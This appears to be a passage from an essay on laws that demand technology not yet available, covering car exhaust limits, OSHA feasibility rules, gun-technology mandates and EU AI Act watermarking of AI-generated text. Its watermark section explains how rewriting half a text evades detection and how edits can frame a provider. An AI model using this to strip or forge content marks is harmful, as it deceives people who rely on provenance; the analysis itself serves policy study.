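# Legal mandates that exceed what engineers can currently deliver: feasibility clauses, technology-forcing standards and safe harbours for effort

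## How laws are written when the technology is not ready

In 2007 the United States Congress ordered the fuel industry to sell 100 million gallons of cellulosic biofuel in 2010, 250 million in 2011 and 500 million in 2012. Cellulosic biofuel is motor fuel made from grasses, wood and farm waste, and nobody produced it on a commercial scale at the time. Congress knew this, and told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to cut each year's figure to the volume the agency expected producers to make. The EPA projected 5 million gallons for 2010 and 6.6 million for 2011. Actual output in both years was zero, according to the federal appeals court decision in *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 2013).

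Autoblog's *Oil companies pay $6.8 million in fines for not using cellulosic* (2012) reported that refiners had to pay penalties for failing to blend a fuel they could not buy. Martin (2012), in *A Swift Kick, or a Polite Tap on the Shoulder*, thought the complaints were overdone because the EPA had by then cut the 2012 target to 8.65 million gallons, less than a large refinery produces in a day. But the industry could produce no more than 22,000 gallons of the fuel that year, Courthouse News reported.

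Legislatures have made similar demands of carmakers, gun manufacturers, telephone companies, websites and, more recently, developers of artificial intelligence. In each case the law requires something engineers cannot yet deliver, and its drafters have to decide what happens if engineers never can.

Some legislators make such demands because they distrust industry's account of what is possible. During the debate on the 1970 limits on car exhaust, Senator John Sherman Cooper argued that companies would not make their maximum effort without fixed standards, though he admitted that nobody knew whether they could succeed (Congressional Record, 1970). The distrust can be well founded. When the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set a limit on airborne lead in workplaces, several industries called it infeasible. The D.C. Circuit (1991) noted in its review of the limit that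 OSHA had found that most employers in the disputed industries had never surveyed their plants to find the source of the lead.

Other legislators want to create a market for a solution. *Radical Technology-Forcing in Environmental Regulation* (McGarity, 1994) gives the example of the pesticide mirex. The US government sprayed mirex on fire ants free of charge, so nobody had a reason to develop a substitute. After the parties to a legal dispute agreed to phase it out over two years, four companies applied to register alternatives before the deadline.

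Some legislators also want to be seen to act. In *Goals Statutes or Rules Statutes*, Schoenbrodt accused Congress of this in the Clean Air Act, saying it set goals but avoided the hard decisions about how to reach them. These motives are hard to tell apart, and one vote can serve all of them. The wording of the statute is better evidence because it determines who loses if the technology does not arrive.

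### Five devices

Drafters have five main devices for dealing with missing technology, and many statutes combine them. The model clauses below are simplified.

| Device | Model wording | Who bears the risk if the technology never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology-forcing standard**: a binding target beyond what existing technology can meet, with a date and a penalty | "From 1 January 2030, no person shall sell an engine that emits more than 1 gram per mile. Penalty: $10,000 per engine." | The regulated firm |
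| **Feasibility hedge**: wording that limits a duty to what is technically feasible, practicable or available | "Employers shall reduce exposure to the extent feasible." | The people whom the law protects |
| **Safe harbour for effort**: a rule that protects a firm from liability if it took specified or reasonable steps, whatever the result | "A provider that took reasonable steps to prevent the harm is not liable for it." | Whoever suffers the harm |
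| **Dormant power**: a legal power enacted before the technology it relies on exists, for use once that technology is available | "This section takes effect one year after the Minister certifies that the technology is available." | The public, which has no protection until the certificate comes |
| **Deferral**: postponement of a duty because the technology or the technical standards are not ready | "In section 4, for '2026' substitute '2028'." | The public during the delay, and firms that spent money to meet the first date |

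American courts have long accepted technology-forcing standards. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld states' power to set emission limits that no feasible commercial technology could yet meet, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (2016). An agency that sets such a standard under a general statute, however, must identify the major steps needed to develop the technology and give plausible reasons to believe that industry can complete them in time.

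The biofuel rule failed in court for a different reason. Congress had asked the EPA for a neutral forecast, but the agency had deliberately favoured high numbers to help the industry grow. A penalty can force new technology only from someone able to develop it, and the D.C. Circuit also thought this pressure was misdirected. The judges parodied the policy as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers," because refiners bought the fuel and had no expertise in making it.

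A feasibility clause protects firms from requirements they cannot meet, but it can leave a measurable risk in place. The US statute on workplace health requires protection "to the extent feasible", words that Congress added after one senator feared that the original text could close every business in the country. In 1992 OSHA limited cadmium in workplace air to 5 micrograms per cubic metre. The agency estimated that 45 years of exposure at that level would still cause between 3 and 15 extra lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers. It did not set a lower limit because of concerns about feasibility, according to *OSHA’s Feasibility Policy* (2016), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*. The EU's AI Act likewise requires AI-generated content to be marked only as far as technically feasible.

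A safe harbour leaves the legal duty unchanged but can shield a firm from liability for breaking it. European product liability law offers a similar defence to manufacturers who can prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time of sale could not have revealed the defect.

The effect of a dormant power depends almost entirely on what triggers it. New Jersey decided in 2002 that its dealers would one day sell only "personalized" handguns, also called smart guns, which fire only for an authorised user. Under the New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the sale of handguns*, the state's Attorney General had to report every six months on whether such guns were available. They would count as available once one production model had been delivered to a dealer anywhere in the United States. Within about 30 months of that point, New Jersey dealers would have to stop selling ordinary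 handguns. The legislature wanted to foster the technology, but the clause gave opponents of the ban a reason to keep the first model off the market. MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014) reported that a smart gun was already on sale in Europe and that the law was part of the reason no American shop stocked one. According to Giffords' *Smart Guns in New Jersey*, the requirement was law from 2003 to 2019 but never took effect.

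California tied a mandate to a certificate that did not establish whether manufacturers could comply. A 2007 statute required new models of semiautomatic pistol to stamp microscopic identifying characters on each cartridge case, once the state's Department of Justice certified that the technology was available to more than one manufacturer free of patent restrictions. The department issued the certificate in 2013, but the state's lawyers later acknowledged that it confirmed only the absence of patent restrictions, not that anyone could build the pistol. Manufacturers sued, arguing that compliance was impossible. In *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. State of California* (2018), the Supreme Court of California assumed that it was, but upheld the statute. The court held that impossibility may justify reading an exception into a law if the legislature would have intended one, but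 does not make the law void, and that this statute allowed no exceptions after the certificate. Justice Chin agreed with the outcome but objected to ruling out exceptions, which stopped later courts from excusing anyone. Older pistol designs stayed on sale, so manufacturers could avoid the requirement by not introducing new ones. A federal judge eventually held that the requirement violated the right to bear arms, an issue unrelated to whether compliance was possible, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Federal Judge Strikes Down California Law* (2023).

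Deferral is the easiest device to use, and it weakens the others. McGarity describes how the deadlines for clean air in American cities stopped forcing technology once it became clear that the EPA would extend or ignore them. A firm that expects an extension has little reason to pay for research, and its lack of progress then becomes the argument for extending the deadline.

### What decides how a feasibility hedge works

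The meaning of "feasible" in a law depends on whose capability is being judged. If it is judged firm by firm, the least capable firm gets the lightest duty. US workplace law instead judges feasibility for the industry. OSHA must show a reasonable possibility that the typical firm can meet the limit in most of its operations, and it may rely on what only the most advanced plants have achieved. The D.C. Circuit explained that when the limit is enforced, an employer that cannot reach the lead limit avoids a penalty by proving that it has cut exposure as far as it feasibly can, and may then make up the difference with respirators.

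In 1981 the US Supreme Court read "feasible" as "capable of being done", so OSHA did not have to weigh the costs of a limit against its benefits. A limit is still economically infeasible if it threatens the existence or competitive structure of an industry, but not merely because it may ruin some marginal firms. As a rule of thumb, OSHA presumes that an industry can afford a limit that costs it less than 1% of revenues and less than 10% of profits. For lead, OSHA set two limits within one industry, 75 micrograms per cubic metre for foundries with fewer than twenty employees and 50 for larger ones.

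Who bears the burden of proof probably matters more than either of these. OSHA bears it, and in 1980 the court found that the agency had proved its lead limit feasible for only ten industries and sent it back to gather evidence on 38 others. Six industries were still in court in 1991, thirteen years after OSHA had issued the limit. The agency does not need certainty, nor does it have to name the device that firms will use to comply. But its evidence comes from site visits, industry surveys and experts who know current practice, and *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* argues that this makes it hard to require more than firms commonly do already. Under the Senate's 1970 car bill, a manufacturer that wanted an extra year had to show that compliance was impossible, so uncertainty about what was possible would count against the manufacturer.

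A feasibility finding goes out of date when the technology improves, so it matters whether anyone reviews it. OSHA did not replace its 1971 limit on silica dust until 2016. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, avoids such a gap by requiring firms to take account of the state of the art when they design a system and while they run it.

### Results, steps and degrees of effort

A performance standard specifies a measurable result and leaves the method open. It needs a criterion and a test protocol, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, which draws on the work of the technology scholar Lee Vinsel. A process duty requires steps such as planning, auditing, documenting or publishing, without fixing a result. A legislature can impose process duties when nobody has agreed on how to measure the result, but a firm can carry out every step and change nothing, a pattern that scholars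 study as symbolic compliance. Performance standards are harder to satisfy through paperwork alone, provided that the test resembles the conditions the legislature cares about.

Some laws set a standard for how good a firm's technology must be, or how hard it must try, instead of fixing a result or listing steps. The phrases used for these standards are easy to confuse. The German Constitutional Court ranked several of them in a 1978 case about atomic energy. *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'*, by Schmitz, applies that case to computer security. The lowest standard is the "generally accepted rules of technology", meaning methods that are proven in practice and that most experts accept. The highest is the "state of science and technology", which includes the latest research even if no one can yet put it to use. The state of the art lies between them and means the most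 effective methods available on the market at a given time. These methods may lag behind the newest research. A method usually qualifies once it is mature enough to go on sale, even if it is not yet generally accepted.

For the phrases most common in statutes, the order from strictest to loosest is roughly this:

1. **State of the art.** The measure is objective, so a firm cannot plead its own lack of money or skill. Cost usually comes in through a separate requirement that measures be proportionate.
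2. **Best available technology** (in EU law, "techniques"). Cost is part of the definition, because a technique counts as available only if the industry can use it under economically and technically viable conditions. In German emissions law this level is the minimum for the state of the art.
3. **Best endeavours.** The firm must try hard, and may have to spend heavily, but honest failure is no breach.
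4. **Reasonable steps.** The firm must do what a sensible firm in its position would do, so its size, budget and knowledge all count.

A duty to use best endeavours excuses failure, but it can cover technology that does not yet exist, which a duty to use the best available technology cannot. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can order an online service to use its best endeavours to develop or source tools that detect child sexual abuse material, according to its *Annual report on notices to deal with terrorism and/or CSEA content* (2025). According to McGarity, best-available-technology duties under the US Clean Water Act brought about very large cuts in conventional water pollution, but industry achieved nearly all of them by fitting existing equipment to the end of the pipe.

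Someone also has to determine what the state of the art is. Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, considers a general definition impossible and points instead to national and international standards and to models that have worked in practice. German industry associations may propose the security standards for their own sectors, but Schmitz warns that they have an interest in getting their existing practice approved.

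### Telling real capability from box-ticking

A law has produced real capability if the result the legislature wanted has measurably improved, at least partly because of the law. Box-ticking is compliance that meets the law's wording with no measured improvement in that result. For both vehicle exhaust and AI models, the test is whether independent measurement shows an improvement, whether the improvement can be traced to the law, and whether it holds up against attempts at evasion.

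Independent measurement is less common than one might expect. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom, in its May 2026 guidance on detection tools for online services, backed accreditation by audit and rejected mandatory independent testing. Attributing an improvement to a law is even harder than measuring it, because it requires judging what firms would have done without the law.

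The American rules on lead in petrol did well on the first two questions and badly on the third. From 1973 the EPA made refiners reduce the lead they added. The Centers for Disease Control, which had no stake in the rules, surveyed urban residents and found that the lead in their blood had fallen. The decline closely followed the drop in leaded petrol that the rules had brought about. Other causes may have contributed, but exhaust was a known source of the lead that people breathed, so the law very likely caused much of the decline.

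Even so, evasion was widespread. The rules were more lenient for small refiners, and McGarity describes new businesses called "blenders" that exploited the exemption by mixing cheap imported petrol with just enough high-octane leaded fuel to stay within it. Leaded petrol also cost less at the pump, so some drivers put it into new cars built for unleaded. The lead poisoned the catalytic converters, so these cars also emitted more carbon monoxide.

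## Car exhaust limits under the US Clean Air Act of 1970

Supporters of technology-forcing standards usually cite one success, the limits on car exhaust that the US Congress set in 1970. They are broadly right that Congress demanded the impossible and that carmakers, despite protesting, were fitting catalytic converters within five years. However, engineers had known about these devices, which turn most of the pollutants in exhaust into harmless gases, since the 1950s. Carmakers also got five or six extra years to meet two of the limits, and Congress loosened the third.

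Before 1970, federal law let regulators demand only what existing technology could deliver, and progress was slow. In 1969 the Department of Justice sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay emission controls, according to the D.C. Circuit's account in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The companies settled. According to a timeline from MIT OpenCourseWare, both California and the federal government stopped waiting for the technology in 1970 and began to force its development.

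### What Congress demanded

The U.S. Congress set the limits in amendments to the Clean Air Act that became law on 31 December 1970. Cars of model year 1975 had to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than the standards for 1970 models allowed. Cars of model year 1976 also had to emit at least 90% less nitrogen oxides than the average that the EPA measured from 1971 cars. The limits came to 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. Cars built in 1970 already had some controls, so the required cuts in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide were about 95% compared with a car that had none.

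A car had to stay within the limits for five years or 50,000 miles. Manufacturers were barred from selling a model without an EPA certificate, with a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car sold in violation. The industry expected to sell at least ten million cars in the 1975 model year, so penalties could in theory reach around $100 billion, but nobody expected the EPA to collect them. About one American job in seven depended on car production, and the D.C. Circuit thought the agency would "undoubtedly never" use its power to shut the industry down. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor, told the Senate that he expected Congress to step in if a shutdown seemed likely.

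Muskie acknowledged that the limits would require industry to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time" (quoted in the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions*, 2006). Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, and others in the industry warned that the 90% cuts "could prevent continued production of automobiles" and do irreparable damage to the economy, according to *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007).

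### The escape clause

Congress did allow for the possibility that the carmakers were right. The clause it wrote worked as follows:

1. From January 1972, a manufacturer could ask the EPA to suspend the 1975 limits for one year. For the nitrogen oxide limit, applications opened a year later.
2. The EPA had to hold a public hearing and decide within 60 days.
3. It could grant the suspension only if four conditions held. The suspension had to be essential to the public interest or to public health. The industry had to have made "all good faith efforts" to comply. The applicant had to establish that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough. And neither a continuing study by the National Academy of Sciences nor other information could have indicated that the technology was available.
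4. If the EPA granted the suspension, it had to set interim limits as strict as available technology allowed, taking cost into account.

The Academy's role is unusual. Congress did not want to depend on the industry's or the regulator's account of what was feasible, so it paid for the Academy's assessment and gave that assessment legal force.

Volvo applied in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors (GM) soon followed. The EPA collected results from 500 test cars. Only one had met the limits, and none had completed the full 50,000 miles. But William Ruckelshaus, the agency's head, refused all five applications in May. He reasoned that the companies had not shown that the technology was unavailable, because the EPA could predict from the companies' own data that they would meet the limits.

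The EPA predicted a car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a "deterioration factor". The Academy had used a factor of 2.5, meaning that emissions would more than double as the catalyst aged. For Ford's cars the EPA used about 0.8, meaning that they would get cleaner with use, and it did not explain why. GM had barely tested the most promising kind of catalyst, so the EPA took the emissions of GM cars without converters and calculated how much a converter tested mainly on Fords would reduce them. The forecast for the three largest carmakers was therefore based on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical GM car. The Academy had reported in January 1972 that the necessary technology was "not available at this time", though it thought the larger companies might be able to meet the limits under certain conditions.

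### Who had to prove what

The four American companies challenged the refusal in court. In February 1973 the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the EPA. The court rejected GM's argument that "available" meant available on the day of the application, and it accepted that the agency could rely on forecasts. It also agreed that the law did not protect every model or engine size, as long as buyers in general could still get new cars.

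However, the judges departed somewhat from the statute's wording on the burden of proof. The carmakers had to produce evidence because they held the data, and they had done so by showing that no car had passed the full test. The court held that the EPA then had to show that its forecasting method was reliable, and that it had failed to do so.

The judges justified this by comparing the harm that each possible mistake would do. The Academy had estimated that a one-year delay would do little harm to the air, because 1974 models already emitted 80% less hydrocarbons and 69% less carbon monoxide than cars without emission controls. Wrongly refusing a delay could put people out of work. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued at the hearing that refusing was the safer choice, because the agency could relax the limits later if it turned out to be wrong but could not take back an unnecessary delay.

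The court answered Allen by considering what would happen if Ford, which the judges believed to be ahead, spent the money and met the limits while GM failed. The government would then relax the limits for GM's sake, leaving Ford with cars that cost more and drove worse than GM's. Late relaxation would therefore penalise the company that complied. This is a good argument against relaxing the limits at the last minute, but a weaker one for relaxing them early, which also discourages research.

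Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with sending the case back but objected to his colleagues' method. He wrote that he did not know enough about deterioration factors to say whether the EPA's statistics were valid. He thought courts should make agencies let people who understand their technical assumptions challenge them.

### The suspension of 1973

Ruckelshaus held new hearings in March. The U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) reproduces his ruling of 11 April. By then, six GM cars had completed 50,000 miles, and three of them met the 1975 limits at the end. The EPA redid its forecast with more data and a 95% confidence level, and found that GM could certify cars making up at least 93% of its sales, Ford 55%, American Motors and International Harvester 26% each, and Chrysler none. The court had thought two months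 earlier that GM was lagging, but the new forecast put it well ahead of Ford.

The figure for the industry as a whole was 66%. Ruckelshaus did not consider that enough to meet demand. He also worried about production, because nobody had ever mass-produced these catalysts and the industry would need more than ten million in the first year. He said he might have discounted such warnings if they had come only from carmakers, but two firms that made catalysts or their components gave similar warnings, even though a delay would reduce their sales.

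He suspended the limits for a year and set interim ones in their place. Most models could meet the national interim limit without a catalyst, but a stricter limit for California would require catalysts on practically every passenger car sold there. Each company would therefore have to learn to build catalyst cars across its range. Because California accounted for about a tenth of national sales, a production failure would not stop the whole industry.

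| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National limit, 1974 models | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Limit under the 1970 law | 0.41 (1975) | 3.4 (1975) | 0.4 (1976) |
| National interim limit, 1975 models | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| California interim limit, 1975 models | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Limit after the 1977 amendments | 0.41 (1980) | 3.4 (1981) | 1.0 (1981) |

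The good-faith condition was much harder to apply than the technical ones. Chrysler had spent between a sixth and a tenth of what Ford or GM spent on emission control, and about a third as much per dollar of sales. Engelhard's catalysts had performed best in Chrysler's own tests, but in September 1972 Chrysler chose a competitor whose equivalent product it had never tried on a car. The choice saved about $5 a car. Engelhard's representatives testified that Chrysler had also held the firm's outspoken evidence at the 1972 hearings against Engelhard. Ruckelshaus could not determine whether this was true, but he found that Chrysler had sacrificed technical progress to save money.

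He then ruled, "with serious reservations", that Chrysler had acted in good faith. A finding of bad faith could have closed the company in 1975 and put its workers out of work, and he did not believe Congress wanted that unless bad faith was nearly certain. Any test of effort is hard to enforce when failing it would destroy a large employer.

The ruling also contains some evidence that the original refusal had worked. The carmakers had cut short their normal testing and committed money to factories before finishing the designs so that they could still fit catalysts to every 1975 car. Ruckelshaus described the progress of the previous eleven months as impressive. The carmakers would probably have moved more slowly if he had granted the suspension in May 1972.

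### What the carmakers built

In the 1974 model year, no new car sold in the United States had a catalyst. In 1975, according to the National Research Council, 81% had a two-way catalyst, which burns off hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide over platinum and similar metals. That was far more cars than the interim limits required. One likely reason is that carmakers had been meeting earlier limits by adjusting the engine, which hurt fuel economy and made cars stall and hesitate. A catalyst cleaned the exhaust after it left the engine, so engineers could undo some of those adjustments.

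Congress postponed the final limits in 1974, during the oil crisis, and again in 1977. The car limits were the hardest issue for legislators to resolve in the 1977 amendments, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1977). The amendments moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981, and raised the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. Congress did not order a further 60% cut in nitrogen oxides until 1990, to take effect from 1994. That cut brought the limit back to about 0.4 grams per mile, eighteen years after the date set in the 1970 law.

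Even the looser nitrogen oxide limit required new technology. A three-way catalyst removes all three pollutants at once, but only if the engine burns air and petrol in a ratio very close to 14.7 to 1 by weight. Holding that ratio in traffic takes an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a computer that keeps correcting the fuel supply. The share of new cars with a three-way catalyst or fuel injection rose from 5% in 1980 to 69% in 1981.

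Gerard and Lave (2005), in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, use the introduction of these controls as a case study in implementing a technology-forcing law, and the National Research Council took its yearly figures partly from their earlier work. The jumps in 1975 and 1981 are strong evidence that the law determined when carmakers adopted the technology. Both coincide with new limits, and it is hard to think of another reason for most of an industry to change its exhaust systems in a single year.

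### Did the law force invention?

Adoption is not invention, and the best available evidence on invention comes from patents. Lee and colleagues collected 2,098 successful US patent applications for car emission controls that firms filed between 1970 and 1998. They used the cost of the emission equipment on each car as a measure of how strict the rules were, and then estimated how patenting varied with it. In simplified form, their model is:

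expected patents = exp(*a* + *b* × equipment cost + controls)

The value of *b* measures how strongly patenting rose with the cost of compliance, and the researchers estimated it separately for seven periods. Their controls included overall patenting in car technology, so that they would not mistake a general rise in car patenting for an effect of the law.

They found a positive and significant *b* in 1970–73 and in 1990–93, when Congress passed its two most demanding laws, and the earlier effect was larger. It held for both carmakers and their suppliers. Between those periods the effect disappeared or turned slightly negative. Patenting fell from the mid-1970s, as the deadlines slipped, and stayed below fifty patents a year until the late 1980s. American firms also became more inventive relative to foreign ones, but only in the early 1970s.

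This fits the view that strict limits produce research and delays discourage it, but the estimate for the early 1970s is less reliable than it looks. The data start in 1970, so they include almost nothing from before the law for comparison. Lee and colleagues also assumed that equipment costs did not change between 1970 and 1972, which leaves little variation for estimating *b* in the most important period. And counting patents gives a trivial improvement the same weight as a breakthrough.

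The engineer Eugene Houdry developed a catalytic converter for cars in the 1950s, but leaded petrol ruined it, and carmakers had no reason to buy one. California tried to give them one in the 1960s by requiring control devices once someone had shown that they worked. Independent companies developed four devices, but the carmakers introduced their own controls instead, according to the Air & Waste Management Association (2009). Many of the independent developers left the business, saying that the process was too unreliable to justify the investment.

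The 1970 law set a date by which every carmaker would need to buy some way of meeting the limits, so suppliers like Engelhard could expect a return on research. It also gave them a reason to contradict their customers in public. At both sets of EPA hearings, catalyst makers provided evidence of what was possible that the agency could not have got from the car companies alone.

Catalysts needed unleaded petrol, which carmakers did not sell. The EPA therefore issued a separate rule requiring fuel suppliers to make petrol with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon generally available by July 1974. Chrysler predicted that the rule would add 4 cents to the price of a gallon, but a consultancy study that Ruckelshaus found more persuasive put the extra production cost at under a quarter of a cent. Without the fuel rule, the limits on cars would probably have failed, however hard the carmakers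 tried.

The law mainly forced the development and adoption of the two-way catalyst, since engineers already knew the principle but lacked a catalyst that lasted 50,000 miles, factories that could make millions of them, and suitable fuel. The three-way system has a better claim to be a forced invention, because it joined the catalyst to sensors and electronics that cars had not had before. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth argues that carmakers would probably not have begun this work without regulation, but that by the 1980s engineers were pursuing it for its own sake and had started to computerize the car, which Congress had not planned.

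The carmakers' claimed inability to meet the 1975 limits was partly a result of their earlier decision to keep the conventional engine. Honda, by contrast, had redesigned the combustion chamber so that fuel burned more cleanly, and every Honda that the EPA tested by 1973 met the limits easily without a catalyst. Ruckelshaus thought that large numbers of 1975 cars could probably have complied if American companies had begun work on such engines early in 1971, though he acknowledged that this was hindsight. By 1973 it was too late, because converting their factories would take more than five years.

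The law may not have been the cheapest way to clean the air. *Looking Back at Fifty Years of the Clean Air Act*, a review of research on the law's effects, concludes that programmes of tradable pollution permits have cut emissions further and at lower cost than conventional mandates. Still, the extra cost per car was bearable. The Academy estimated in 1973 that a 1975 car with a catalyst would cost about $160 more than one with 1973 controls, of which the catalyst itself made up only $57.

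### An electric-car mandate that came too early

In 1990 California's Air Resources Board ordered the largest carmakers to ensure that 2% of the cars they sold in the state in 1998 produced no exhaust emissions, rising to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice this meant battery-electric cars. Lee and colleagues class this mandate with the catalytic converter as a demand for radical change, but it required a bigger change. Carmakers could fit a catalyst to the exhaust pipe of an existing model, whereas an electric car needed a different power source, and no supplier had a battery that was close to good enough.

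The mandate failed by its own timetable. In 1996, after an expert panel advised that suitable batteries would not be ready in time, the board dropped the targets for 1998 to 2002. Later changes let companies earn much of their credit with hybrids and very clean petrol cars.

The board never repealed the mandate, however, and it let carmakers trade the credits. When Tesla reported its first quarterly profit in 2013, of about $11 million, its revenue included some $68 million from selling these credits to other manufacturers. California had in effect made established carmakers subsidise a new competitor. The mandate was only partly responsible for modern electric cars, because the lithium-ion batteries that made them practical came out of the market for portable electronics. But it gave Tesla a crucial source of income once those batteries existed.

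### Passing the test without meeting the limit

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed the official exhaust test without complying with the law. Their software detected the laboratory test from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. It ran the nitrogen oxide controls in full during the test and turned them down on the road.

The EPA and California tested prototypes and also used cars, some with around 100,000 miles on them, as the National Research Council described in 2006. But a car with software that recognised a laboratory test could pass at any mileage. Volkswagen's cheating came to light because researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, drove cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. In their 2014 results, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times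 the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW diesel in the same study mostly stayed within the limit, so the standard was achievable. In 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of using an illegal "defeat device", and the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

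## Marking AI-generated content under the EU AI Act

The 1970 car limits set a figure in grams per mile and a deadline for manufacturers to meet it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a deadline but no figure for a requirement that may be just as hard to meet. Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take account of the limits of each type of content, the cost, and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

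The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Two documents largely determine what companies must do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the article, but only the EU's Court of Justice can do so authoritatively. The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, lists measures that companies can sign up to as a way of showing that they comply.

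The Guidelines define the four adjectives. A solution is effective if it lets people tell a system's artificial content from other content, and reliable if it does so accurately under normal conditions. It is robust if it still works after ordinary alterations and deliberate attacks. It is interoperable if detection works across different companies' systems.

### Four ways to recognise AI content

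A watermark is a pattern the provider embeds in the content itself. In an image, it consists of pixel changes that viewers cannot see but software can detect. In text, it is usually a slight bias in word choice.

Signed metadata is a record, stored in the file, that AI generated the content. The provider signs the record with a private cryptographic key, so anyone can check where it came from and whether somebody has altered it. C2PA is a standard for such records from a coalition of technology and media companies. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, considers it the only technology that meets the Code's criteria for signed metadata. Forging the signature requires the key, but anyone can delete the record, a screenshot doesn't preserve it, and text copied from a chatbot has no file to store it in.

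With logging, the provider keeps its system's output, or a condensed "fingerprint" of each item, and compares suspect content with its records. This method puts no mark in the content that someone could strip out, but the provider has to store what its users generate, which raises problems of privacy, security and cost.

Forensic detection looks for statistical traces that distinguish AI output from human work or camera recordings, so it needs no mark or log. It is the only one of the four methods that can catch content from a system whose provider ignored the law, but the Code's drafters trusted it least.

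### Why text is the hardest case

An image has millions of pixels in which to hide a pattern. A short essay has a few hundred words, and readers notice if the wrong one appears. Researchers at the University of Maryland published the best-known text watermark in 2023. A simplified version works like this:

1. A secret key sorts the model's vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half.
2. As the model writes, the software nudges it towards green words wherever several words would do.
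3. The detector uses the same key to count the green words in a suspect text. People who do not know the key pick green words about half the time.

The detector then calculates how far the count lies above what chance would produce. For a text of *n* words:

z = (green words − *n*/2) ÷ √(*n*/4)

In a 200-word text, about 100 words would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. If the detector finds 130 green words, z is 30 ÷ 7.07 = 4.24. This is above a threshold of 4, so the detector would label the text AI-generated. Only about one human-written text in 30,000 would reach that threshold by chance.

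Suppose a student rewrites half the text. The 100 untouched words still contain about 65 green ones, but the 100 new words contain only about 50. The total falls to 115 and z falls to 2.12, so the detector doesn't flag the text. The provider could lower the threshold to 2 and catch the student, but it would also accuse about 2% of people who had written every word themselves.

Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts, because z grows with the square root of the length. At the same rates, the detector needs about 180 words to recognise the unedited text and about 710 for the half-rewritten one. The Code requires watermarks on free-form text (text outside a structured file such as a PDF) of more than 200 tokens, the word fragments that models process. That is roughly 150 English words. If we count tokens instead of words, a watermark as strong as the one in this example would just pass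 the detection threshold at 200 tokens, and light editing could defeat it.

The method also depends on the model having a choice of words. After "the capital of France is", only one word is right, whatever its colour. Code has the same problem, since swapping one term for another often breaks a program. The Guidelines exempt source code from marking, though for the different reason that its intended reader is a computer.

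Someone could also edit marked text to make the provider appear responsible for harmful content. Changing four words in the 200-word text could turn sound medical advice into dangerous advice. The expected z would still be about 4.16, so the detector would attribute the dangerous version to the provider. A designer can make forgery from scratch harder by having the key re-sort the vocabulary after each word, based on that word. This makes it harder for an outsider to work out which words are green, but each edit then also disturbs the count for the next word, so the watermark is easier to destroy.

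The Commission paid for an independent expert's study of this problem, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), which was completed in January 2026. The study compared five families of method, including the four described above, and found that none met every requirement. Methods that survive heavy editing can be forged, because a third party can alter a text without removing the mark, while methods that nobody can forge, such as signed metadata, are easy to remove. No method was interoperable without an agreement among providers and with regulators.

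Combining a watermark with signed metadata helps, but an attacker can delete the metadata and then edit the watermarked text. Open-weight models pose a further difficulty because anyone can download and retrain them. Puccetti still concludes that current techniques are effective, robust and reliable apart from a few weaknesses. That seems generous, because one of those weaknesses is that the same mark cannot be both hard to remove and hard to forge.

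### What providers can call infeasible

Points 80 to 88 of the European Commission's Guidelines set out how much the feasibility clause excuses. Providers do not have to satisfy all four requirements with one technique, since the Commission assesses their techniques in combination. It treats feasibility as objective and independent of a particular company's resources, so a start-up cannot plead that it has fewer engineers than Google. OSHA's workplace limits likewise are not relaxed for the firms least able to meet them.

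The Commission limits feasible solutions to those that providers can implement with current technology, so no provider has to use one that is "not yet developed or available on the market". The US Congress took nearly the opposite position on car exhaust in 1970. Under Article 50(2), if nobody invents a durable text watermark, providers have no further duty, and the people deceived by unmarked text bear the loss.

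The Commission defines the state of the art much as German law does, so a paper reporting a better watermark does not change anyone's duty until the technique has matured.

Cost counts too, but the Commission mainly weighs it against the benefit of marking, and gives three examples:

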